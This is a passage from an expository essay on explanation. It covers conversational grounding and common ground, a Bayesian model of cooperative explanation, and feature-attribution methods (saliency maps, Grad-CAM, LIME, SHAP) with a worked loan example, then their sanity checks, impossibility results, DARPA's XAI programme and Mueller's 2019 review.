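Speakers also shape what they say for their particular listener. Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff, sociologists who worked from recordings of ordinary talk, called this recipient design. A speaker who isn't sure the listener will recognize a name or description can offer it with a questioning tone, which they called a try marker. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra?" and the listener replies "yeah, Allegra". The speaker repeats the corrected name and carries on, so the listener has helped to shape a sentence meant for her.

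Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to minimise the work they do between them, not just the listener's share. It is often easier for a speaker to say something imperfect and let the listener help than to get the name right before speaking, though the latter may seem more considerate. Sometimes the speaker has no alternative, because care can't make up for not knowing what the listener knows. Moore and her colleagues defended their reactive programs on much the same grounds.

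Explainers can also check for understanding as they go. An expert helping a novice assemble a pump told him to take the spout, describing it as the little one that looked like the end of an oil can, and waited for an "okay" before saying where to put it. If the novice had picked up the wrong part, the rest of the instruction would have made things worse.

An explanation doesn't have to take place face to face. Unlike speakers and listeners, letter writers can revise before sending, and their readers can reread a difficult passage. But readers can't interrupt at the word that confuses them, and asking about it later takes more effort. Clark and Brennan expected people to ground what they say with whatever methods take the least joint effort in a given medium. They set aside one-way media such as books and newspapers, so their theory gives no direct estimate of how much readers lose when they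 can't reply at all.

Clark's theory does not fit every setting easily either. *Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties in applying it to an interaction recorded during abdominal surgery.

### Common ground with a machine

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark's ideas from conversation to teamwork, using examples such as relay races and driving in traffic. They held that joint activity requires people to intend to work together as well as to adjust to one another, so two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Participants must also be able to predict and redirect one another and maintain enough common ground. These requirements rest on a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating, which obliges participants to repair misunderstandings when they notice them and to tell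 the others if they are dropping out.

Misunderstandings are hardest to repair when nobody notices them. In one of the chapter's examples, Gary arranges for his colleague Dave to give a talk in Vienna that Gary has already given in Scotland. Gary asks his assistant Veronica to send Dave "the presentation", and she sends the slides but not the handouts for an exercise. Dave doesn't ask for the handouts because he doesn't know they exist, and Gary takes this to mean Dave has everything. They discover the mistake by chance the day before Dave leaves.

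Klein and colleagues call this pattern the fundamental common ground breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know that he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask, and the first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation. Letting people ask questions may therefore not be enough, since Dave could have asked at any time.

The same thing can happen between a person and a machine. A pilot enters altitude limits into the flight computer for an approach to one runway, and air traffic control then changes the runway. A human co-pilot would know that the limits still applied, but the computer deletes them when the pilot enters the new runway. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. In a simulator study, 4 of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not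 recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The pilots could have looked at the display, but they had no reason to think it had changed.

Klein and colleagues also considered a traveller who wants directions. Route planners of the time could find the fastest or shortest route, but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the traveller already knows of the area and which landmarks she would recognise. Klein and colleagues thought that no machine then existing or in prospect could fully take on the obligations of a human teammate, and that some future ones might manage about as well as a young child. A traveller can now discuss landmarks with a chatbot, which removes one obstacle, but the chatbot may still miss what she fails to mention.

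William Clancey, who had built GUIDON, objected to calling such systems collaborators. He argued that real collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a project of their own, and he preferred the word "assistant". Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with this view but kept the language of teamwork, partly as an engineering analogy that might help designers avoid unpleasant surprises. Clancey and Gary Klein both later worked on the 2019 review, which uses the language of collaboration.

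### A mathematical model of a helpful answer

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, turned several of these ideas into a model that makes numerical predictions. In their example, Alice is leading Bob through a small town to buy him a snack, and he asks why they are turning east. Four unusual things might be true: Main Street is closed for a parade, Alice needs cash, one of the two shops is closed, or the bank workers are on strike. Bob may believe any combination of these, which gives 16 possible mental models. Alice initially thinks he most likely believes none of them.

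She begins by working out what Bob must believe if he is asking this question now. The model assumes that Bob often asks about a step that surprises him and very rarely asks about one that does not. Writing m for a possible mental model, Bayes' rule gives

p(m | Bob asks now) ∝ p(Bob asks now and did not ask earlier | m) × p(m)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Bob's earlier silence counts as evidence too. If some mental model would have made a previous step surprising, and Bob let that step pass, then he probably doesn't hold that model.

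Alice then considers what she could say. For each statement u, r(m, u) is the mental model that Bob would have after hearing it. The value of the statement is

V(u) = E[ p(eₜ | r(m, u)) + γ · p(eₜ₊₁ | r(m, u)) + γ² · p(eₜ₊₂ | r(m, u)) + … ]

Here eₜ is the step Bob asked about, and the later terms are for steps still to come. E is an average over the mental models Bob might have, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each one is. The number γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much she cares about sparing him later confusion. A statement therefore scores well if it leaves Bob expecting what Alice is doing and what she will do next.

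Talking also has a cost, c(u). It rises with the number of things Alice mentions, and rises again for each one that Bob probably knows already, since telling people what they know can seem condescending. She chooses each statement with probability

P(u) ∝ exp( β · (V(u) − c(u)) )

and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best one.

In the simplest scenario, the turn east makes sense only if Alice needs cash, so Bob's question suggests that he does not know she does. She can tell him by answering, "Because I need cash." If she added that Main Street is open, Bob would be just as well informed about the route. But the answer would be longer and include something he probably assumed already, so the model favours the shorter one.

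Chandra's team asked 100 people to choose what Alice should say across 15 scenarios, and excluded five who failed the comprehension checks. The model's predictions matched the choices closely (r² = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). The fit dropped to 0.51 without the extra penalty for telling Bob what he already knows. It was 0.81 when the modelled Alice ignored Bob's future confusion, and 0.86 when she assumed he knew of nothing unusual instead of inferring his beliefs. So in this small town, a standard assumption about the listener predicted people's choices almost as well as inferring what Bob believed, although the inference did matter in some scenarios.

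In one of those, Bob lets an earlier step pass without comment, and Alice infers that he probably knows one of the shops is closed. Gary drew the same kind of conclusion from Dave's silence, but less cautiously, since silence only shifts probabilities in the model. Alice gives one answer and the exchange ends without her checking whether she was right, so the model covers recipient design but not grounding. The participants were also choosing explanations for an imaginary Bob, so their choices show what people think a helpful explainer would say, not whether it would have helped.

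Chandra and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People ask for explanations of facts that surprise nobody, such as why the sky is blue. A chess player who knows all the rules has no mistake in her model of the game for Alice to correct, but she may still need someone to explain a queen sacrifice because she hasn't seen the checkmate several moves ahead.

### Can a false account explain?

Chandra's team had to add a separate rule that Alice could say only true things, because the formula rewards anything that makes Bob expect what happens. A false statement could do that just as well as a true one if Bob believed it.

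The philosophers Kitcher and Salmon had made a similar objection to van Fraassen in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), where they argued that he places no limits on what can count as relevant. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the planets at that moment. If a questioner has that relation in mind, the planets' positions are a relevant answer by definition. Every statement in the answer is true, but the answer explains nothing, even if it suits the questioner.

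A defender can reply that van Fraassen judges answers against accepted knowledge, and modern science does not recognise astral influence. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another part of his 1980 book, he held that an explanation must come from an acceptable theory. This requirement rules out astrology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the verdict then depends mostly on current science. When scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something, van Fraassen's account offers them little help.

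Kitcher and Salmon also thought that if van Fraassen set limits strong enough to exclude bad answers, he would have to give up a central part of his philosophy. He would have to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, but he held that explanatory power is a reason to use a theory, not to believe it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replied that they had misunderstood the role of context, which in van Fraassen's theory affects both whether a question arises and how people should evaluate the answers.

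The process view does not depend on the outcome of this argument. Even Hempel could accept that people's interests determine which question they are asking, but not that their interests also determine whether an answer to a fully specified question explains anything. An explainer can tailor an answer to a listener, and check that the listener has followed it, without making that second claim. Someone who asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones should hear about the cold weather, because the seals were faulty on the earlier launches too. As Hilton observed, the engineers would still have good reason to redesign the seals.

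## Saliency maps and feature attributions, from 2013

When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN could print a rule, but a neural network has numerical weights instead of rules. Training sets these weights through many small adjustments, and no single weight has a reason behind it that a program could put into English. Researchers who wanted to explain a network's output therefore had to calculate something to show users before they could think about how to discuss it with them. From 2013 onwards, much of the work went into that calculation, and the user's part in explanation shrank to looking at the result.

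### Maps from gradients

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered up patches of a photograph to find out which ones affected a classifier's output. The method is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to run again for every patch.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described a much faster method. A classifier computes a score S for each class. If the score for "dog" were simply a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel counts. A deep network's score is far more complicated than that, but close to any particular image I₀ a weighted sum is a fair approximation:

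S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here w is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes very slightly. The saliency map M ignores the sign of these rates and keeps the largest of the three colour channels at each position:

M(i, j) = max over channels of |w(i, j, channel)|

Back-propagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole map in a single pass. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a bright pixel as one where a small change affects the score a lot.

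The map measures precisely how tiny changes to each pixel would affect the class score, but not what would happen if the dog's ears were missing. Because it ignores whether each effect is positive or negative, a bright pixel may be evidence for the class or against it. Simonyan's team tested the maps by using them to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but this was respectable for a network whose training labels never indicated where the objects were.

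Rudin's maps for "husky" and "flute" looked alike. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues had already found the same problem in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They applied guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that drops negative signals as they pass back through the network, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The maps for the two animals were almost identical.

Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on a later stage of the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid showing where it found its pattern. In the last of these layers the patterns may correspond to parts of objects, and the grid still records roughly where they are. For a class with score y, Grad-CAM first averages how sensitive the score is to feature map Aₖ over its Z cells:

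αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps, each weighted by its α:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes. In the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to fit the photograph. It looks much like a map made by covering patches of the photograph but takes orders of magnitude less computation.

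A Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers the cat, and the one for "dog" covers the dog. Selvaraju's team acknowledged that the map is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" specifically. They therefore multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map, which is sharp enough to show the animal's stripes. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, appears to give exactly the reason a user would want, but it later failed a basic test.

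### LIME's local linear fit

Computing gradients requires access to the inside of a network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to work on any classifier using only the ability to feed it inputs and read its outputs. The paper takes the product view of explanation, defining explaining a prediction as "presenting textual or visual artifacts" that help people understand how parts of the input relate to the prediction.

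To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model g to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In general terms it looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

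where f is the classifier, x is the input and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L is the error of the simple model:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

with πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of patches it keeps. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Since g is a weighted sum, its coefficients serve as the attributions. LIME shows only K of them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K could depend on how much a user can handle, but they kept K constant and left other values to future work.

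Their best example is a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this list hardly needs a conversation to recognize that the program has learned a quirk of the data, because they already know which kinds of words should be on it.

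Ribeiro's team also described two cases in which LIME must fail. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can reveal the reason, because every patch is sepia. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will match its behaviour. LIME can, however, estimate how well its explanation fits the classifier and report that to the user.

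### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation. Each starts from a base value φ₀ and adds one number for each of the M features:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

To choose the numbers, Lundberg and Lee then turned to game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee treated the features as the members and the model's score as the earnings.

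Let v(S) be the average score the model gives when we know only the features in a set S. The contribution of feature i is the change in v when we learn its value. Because the size of that change can depend on what we already know, the Shapley value averages it over every order in which we could learn the features:

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Lundberg and Lee called the resulting attributions SHAP values. They proved that these are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall. With its usual settings, LIME does not satisfy all three.

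The proof is a strong reason to prefer SHAP to other ways of dividing up a score, but it does not show that users want the score divided up. Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's average score for every subset of features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so most software estimates the values, often by assuming that the features are independent.

### One rejected applicant

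In an invented example small enough to calculate by hand, a bank's model scores each applicant using two facts about them, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50.

| | Missed a payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| High income | 0.60 | 0.725 |

Half of all applicants have a low income, a fifth have missed a payment, and the two facts are independent. One applicant has a low income and has missed a payment. She scores 0.30, and the bank turns her down.

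If we know nothing about an applicant, the expected score is the average over everybody:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.60

If we know only that her income is low, it is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.50. If we know only that she missed a payment, it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45. If we know both, it is 0.30.

We can learn these facts in two orders. If income comes first, it lowers the expected score from 0.60 to 0.50, and the missed payment then lowers it to 0.30. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.45, and income then lowers it to 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives

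φ(income) = (−0.10 − 0.15) / 2 = −0.125

φ(missed payment) = (−0.20 − 0.15) / 2 = −0.175

The two add up to −0.30, the full distance between the average applicant and her.

A bar chart of these values would put the missed payment above her income, although changing her income would raise her score more. With a high income she would score 0.60, a gain of 0.30, and with a clean record she would score 0.55, a gain of 0.25. From the chart, she might conclude that the missed payment did her more harm and that she would gain the most without it.

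The calculation is correct. Half of all applicants have a low income, so the average score already includes half of the penalty for a low income. Only a fifth have missed a payment, so four fifths of that penalty remains to count against her. The attribution depends on how unusual a fact is as well as on how it affects the score. This resembles Hilton's account of how people choose a cause by comparing a case with what normally happens. The Shapley values are therefore a reasonable answer if she wants to know what sets her apart from the typical applicant.

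She may instead want to know why she scored lower than a friend with a high income and a clean record. We can then use the friend's facts as the starting point instead of the average. Income now gets about −0.24 and the missed payment about −0.19, so the order reverses. The order also reverses, with the same model, if half of all applicants have missed a payment instead of a fifth. In van Fraassen's terms, the base value is a contrast class, and whoever sets up the software chooses it, usually without asking her.

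Her neighbour has the same low income but has never missed a payment. He scores 0.55, and the bank approves his loan.

| | Applicant | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Income (low for both) | −0.125 | −0.094 |
| Payment record | −0.175 | +0.044 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Score with a high income | 0.60 | 0.725 |

If the two compare letters, they may suspect that the bank treated the same income differently. In a sense it did, because in this model income matters less for someone with a clean record. But they can't learn that rule from either number, and his income has a negative attribution even though he got the loan.

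The applicant can learn from her values how the model's score for her compares with the average, and one principled way to divide the difference. She can't learn which change would help her most, or whether either would be enough. Either would be, but the values don't show this because the calculation doesn't use the pass mark of 0.50. They also don't show whether it is fair to use these two facts, or whether she could do anything about a payment she has already missed. Someone with access to the model could answer the questions about changes in seconds by running it again with different inputs, but they would first have to know that she was asking them.

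### Does the map depend on the network?

We can check the loan example because we can see the whole model. With a photograph and a large network, people usually judged a saliency map by whether it looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this test can be badly misleading.

In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and redrew the map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. In another test they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, this network could only guess on new ones. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't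 be showing how images relate to labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random. The stripes on the tiger cat may therefore have come mostly from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training, and found them strikingly similar.

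Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Somebody looking at the map could easily have missed this change.

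Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and failing it is not always conclusive either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test, but reports Binder and colleagues' objection that similarity scores can stay deceptively high when randomisation starts from the top layer, because some of the image's structure survives.

A method's result on one network also may not carry over to another. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, changed substantially in Adebayo's test with shuffled labels. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases from photographs, ran the weight test on 40 images of apple plants. When only the final classifying layer was randomized, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 only when deeper layers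 were randomized too. Yet SmoothGrad was better at locating the diseased spots.

That combination is a reason for caution about another common way to grade maps, checking whether the colour falls on the right object, because an edge detector may do quite well on that test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that bigger networks do not reliably improve the scores. A higher score would not by itself mean that the map was more faithful.

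### What nobody can infer from an attribution

The loan applicant misread her chart because she took an attribution as a prediction of how changing a feature would change her score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for flexible models, such predictions can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score over a baseline. A linear method, in their sense, treats each feature separately whenever the model does.

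The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model with a single input, such as income. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, whether the model's curve is rising or falling at her income. We can also give her any attribution we like by leaving the curve near her income unchanged and bending it far away, which changes the average. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same method works with many inputs.

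They stated the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with income. Specificity is the lowest chance, over all the models in which it rises, that the user gets this right. Sensitivity is the same for models in which it falls. Someone who tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, and the theorem says that no use of the attribution can do better:

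specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result requires a class of models rich enough to combine any local behaviour with bends elsewhere, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It also requires a baseline that includes values some distance from the applicant's own. It does not apply to linear models, where attributions work well. Strictly, it doesn't cover the loan model either, because the proof assumes continuous inputs and that model's income input is only low or high.

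The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that some possible model would mislead the user, but the networks people actually train might not. Bilodeau's team tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and checked the attributions against what the networks did when one feature at a time was varied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method was near chance. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because the researchers tested individual pixels, and people who look at a heat map pay attention to regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some reason to think this matters. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very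 simple functions if the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, over 90% of the time, whether a reasonably smooth model is sensitive to a 10-pixel watermark. Four runs are enough for the loan model. Like the process view, this advice starts with someone's question, but a developer could follow it without speaking to a user.

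*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of models that could have produced the applicant's score with the subset that would also have produced her explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the subset is less complex than the full set, where complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if all we know about a model is that it is differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if we know that the model is simple enough, for instance that the tree is shallow. It also helps if the developer guarantees that a gradient explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood around the applicant.

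Günther's group concluded that explanations of this sort, in their current form, could hardly satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. That may well be true for an auditor, who needs to learn about the model, but the argument is less convincing for a loan applicant. Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with a high income", are also uninformative without further assumptions, but this one would still tell the applicant what she wanted to know, even if it barely narrows down what the rest of the model looks like.

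The choice of which model to explain also matters. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, considered two features that carry much the same information, such as annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining a credit model on the same data with a different random starting point can change which of the two it relies on more. If the ranking of the features then stays the same, it must be wrong about one of the models, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once, where complete means that it puts every feature in order. They checked the proof by computer and found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

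They propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more models and reporting features as tied where their order is uncertain. The theorem concerns how important features are to a model as a whole, so it does not directly apply to one applicant's letter. But a bank that retrains its model every month may give different main reasons for the same decisions.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) concluded from this work that attributions mean something only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the reference point and the way the method fills in missing features. They therefore recommended that researchers state those assumptions, and proposed a ten-item checklist for doing so. The checklist would help a specialist a great deal, but our applicant would need someone to explain it.

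### Why compute explanations at all?

Despite these results, computed explanations have some advantages over a conversation. They are usually quick to compute. A gradient map takes one backward pass through the network. In 2016, LIME could explain a prediction by a model made up of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, although explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Computed explanations also don't need the handwritten knowledge that the explainers of the 1980s relied on.

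Saliency maps and feature attributions are also repeatable. With the same model, input and settings, a gradient or an exact Shapley calculation gives the same result every time, and so do methods that use random samples if the developer fixes the random seed. A bank can apply one procedure to a million applicants, and an auditor can rerun it years later. A human explainer or a chatbot may give different reasons to two people in the same circumstances.

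The most important advantage here is that researchers can test a computed explanation for faithfulness without recruiting participants. Adebayo's group found this way that some popular maps did not depend on the network, and Bilodeau's group compared attributions with what the models actually did. Designers of explanatory dialogues need computed evidence of this kind too, because without it a dialogue's replies may be no better founded than those of the travel assistant that pleased David.

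Even so, the applicant could draw the wrong conclusion about her income from correctly calculated Shapley values. Experiments on users are needed to find out whether people do better with such explanations.

### The delivery model

DARPA tried to connect the two kinds of evidence in its explainable AI programme. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the agency drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves. Grad-CAM was among the techniques, and one team included two of its inventors. A twelfth team, which included Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Clancey, studied the psychology of explanation.

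*Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides about the programme, lists six questions that users have: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it and how they can correct an error. A feature attribution at best partly answers the first. Answering the others requires a contrast with an alternative, knowledge of the system's general behaviour or a way to change the system.

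Gunning and Aha set out the programme's model of explanation in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. A user receives a recommendation with an explanation, which improves the user's mental model of the system. The better mental model improves performance on the task, and the user comes to trust the system when it deserves trust and to doubt it when it doesn't. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) presented this chain of effects as a hypothesis and proposed a measure for each link, starting with a checklist that independent researchers could apply before any user saw the explanation.

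This was more demanding than asking whether a map looked right. Gunning and Aha acknowledged that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but insisted on experiments with people. Breaking the process into links also lets researchers find where an explanation fails. In the loan example, the attribution is correct, and the first failure is in the applicant's mental model, because she thinks the missed payment is the more useful thing to change.

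However, the chain begins when the user receives an explanation rather than when something puzzles her. The planned evaluations followed the same logic. They compared a system that explained every decision with versions that gave partial explanations or none, and with an ordinary system that could not explain its decisions. Such comparisons can show whether giving more explanation helps, but not whether letting users ask follow-up questions would have helped more.

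Not everyone in the programme worked this way. A team at Berkeley planned explanations that took account of what the user believed, and one at the research company PARC named its project after common ground. Hoffman and colleagues themselves wrote, in the report that set out the chain, that being an explanation is not a property of statements and that "it is an interaction". They later revised the model. Mueller and colleagues had a first version of their review ready by February 2018, nine months after the programme began.

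## The 2019 review and the studies of people explaining

In February 2019, Mueller and colleagues released an expanded version of their review, with nearly 200 more references and a new part on experiments in which people used explainable systems. The bibliography takes up about 60 pages. The Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

Mueller's team called the review "necessarily selective". They wanted a compendium of key ideas, read many of the articles in detail and gave most space to those that seemed most relevant to explainable AI. For the part on experiments, they required that the system have or simulate a non-trivial algorithm and that people had evaluated its explanations in some way. But systematic reviewers in medicine would also fix their search terms beforehand and report the studies that went against their conclusion. A compendium can show that an idea turns up in several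 fields, but not how often the evidence contradicts it. Clancey had built GUIDON, and Klein had written about common ground between people and machines, so they were partly assessing their own tradition.

### Candidate explanations

Mueller and colleagues hold that a candidate explanation becomes an explanation only if it has a good effect on the person who receives it. Whether it does depends on what the system offers and on the user's beliefs, situation and goals. Suppose Margaret, whose health app showed her an adherence score of 61%, did not know what the score measures, had nobody to ask and only wanted to decide whether to bother her doctor. The score might not explain the alert to her, but the same line on the doctor's screen during an appointment might explain it at once. It also follows that material nobody meant as an explanation can become one, since a plain description of what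 a system does may be all that a user with the right background needs.

There is separate evidence for each of the four. In 2015, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo found that people think better of explanations that give a mechanism than of ones that only report a pattern. In one of their examples, the pattern is that visitors to a museum's portrait gallery are more likely to donate, and the mechanism is that seeing faces makes people feel more sociable and generous. So part of an explanation's quality does lie in its content. A feature attribution is closer to the statement about the gallery, because it indicates that an input mattered but not how.

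Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showed a year later that a learner's goals help determine which explanation counts as good, and the review's claim relies on this kind of dependence. Beliefs also matter, because people defend them. In 2001, Feltovich and colleagues described "knowledge shields", arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding from information that contradicts it. A user can read an accurate chart and use such an argument to dismiss it, and an explainer who never hears the user's reasoning won't find out.

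The most direct evidence that the situation matters is another of Lamia Alam's results, which Mueller and colleagues reported in 2021. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. A program can detect that it has changed its diagnosis without a reply from the user, so this result supports explaining at the right moment more than explaining through conversation.

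The definition's weak point is the phrase "good effect". Mueller and colleagues list truthfulness among the features of good explanations, but add that inaccurate ones sometimes work better for some users and purposes. They also allow that a user may prefer a simple and perhaps even misleading explanation if it prevents a mistake. On that reading, the travel assistant's reply to David might meet the definition. The reviewers clearly didn't want this result, because they also warn against justifications that persuade people to accept a system without telling them about its limits. But to exclude it, they would have to require faithfulness as well.

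### Ten questions that prompt an explanation

A user's goals also affect when an explanation is worth having. Mueller and colleagues collected ten questions that can trigger an explanation and matched each with what the user hopes to gain from the answer.

| Question | Goal behind it |
|---|---|
| How do I use it? | Getting the main task done |
| How does it work? | A feeling of satisfaction |
| What did it just do? | A feeling of knowing enough |
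| What does it achieve? | Usefulness |
| What will it do next? | Trust and reliance |
| How much effort will this take? | Getting the main task done |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Control |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Adapting, or finding a way around them |
| What would it have done if x was different? | Curiosity, trust and reliance |
| Why didn't it do z? | Curiosity, trust and reliance |

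The table of ten questions does not include the simplest one, why the system did what it did. That was the first of the six questions on Gunning's slides, and most saliency maps and attributions try to answer it. The table has only the contrastive version of it, why the system did not do something else. Several of the ten questions are not about any single output.

The reviewers took the questions from the literature and did not count what users ask, so the table doesn't show how common each question is. Some users ask nothing because they don't care how a system works and just want to do their job.

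A complete explanation would have to answer all ten questions, but a user may care about only one or two, so somebody has to find out which. A limited set of questions may be enough for this. Kulesza and colleagues built a system in 2011 that offered only nine "why" and "why not" questions, and Mueller's team thought this fitted the idea that the number of triggers is limited. If it is, a menu with ten good answers would meet much of the need, and designers could prepare much of it in advance. This seems to me the simplest reply to the process view, and the review contains no direct answer to it. However, a menu gives the system no way to find out that a user chose the wrong question or misread the answer.

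### A consensus made of citations

The review goes further by describing explaining as co-adaptive, meaning that both sides change. The explainer and the learner each need some idea of what the other is thinking, including what the other believes they are thinking. Mueller and colleagues contrast this with the assumption behind some early expert and tutoring systems that only the human has to learn. Explaining also can't stop once an explanation has been delivered, they say, for a practical reason: some systems keep learning while people use them, so an explanation that was right at first may become wrong.

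The 2019 review reports a "broad consensus" that explanation is a dialogue. It makes this claim in one sentence, with references to 18 works, including Moore and Swartout's critique of expert systems, Sacks and Schegloff's research on ordinary talk, and three works by Douglas Walton, who proposed models of explanatory dialogue on theoretical grounds. The reviewers ran no experiment to test the consensus view. Agreement among people who built dialogue systems or theorised about them is weak evidence that users understand more when they can reply.

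Elsewhere the review makes a more modest claim. Its list of hypotheses from psychology includes "Explanation can be a collaborative process", which allows for many explanations that are not collaborative. Mueller's team also warn that most of the psychological research used college students solving simplified problems, or schoolchildren, and that researchers often generalise from such studies to people's understanding of complex computer systems. They present four groups of psychological models as diagrams. Only one is explicitly about two people, and the others mostly describe people explaining things to themselves. The two-person model comes from Johnson and Johnson, who transcribed experts explaining statistical analysis to novices and found that the experts added new facts or instructions once a step in the task was complete.

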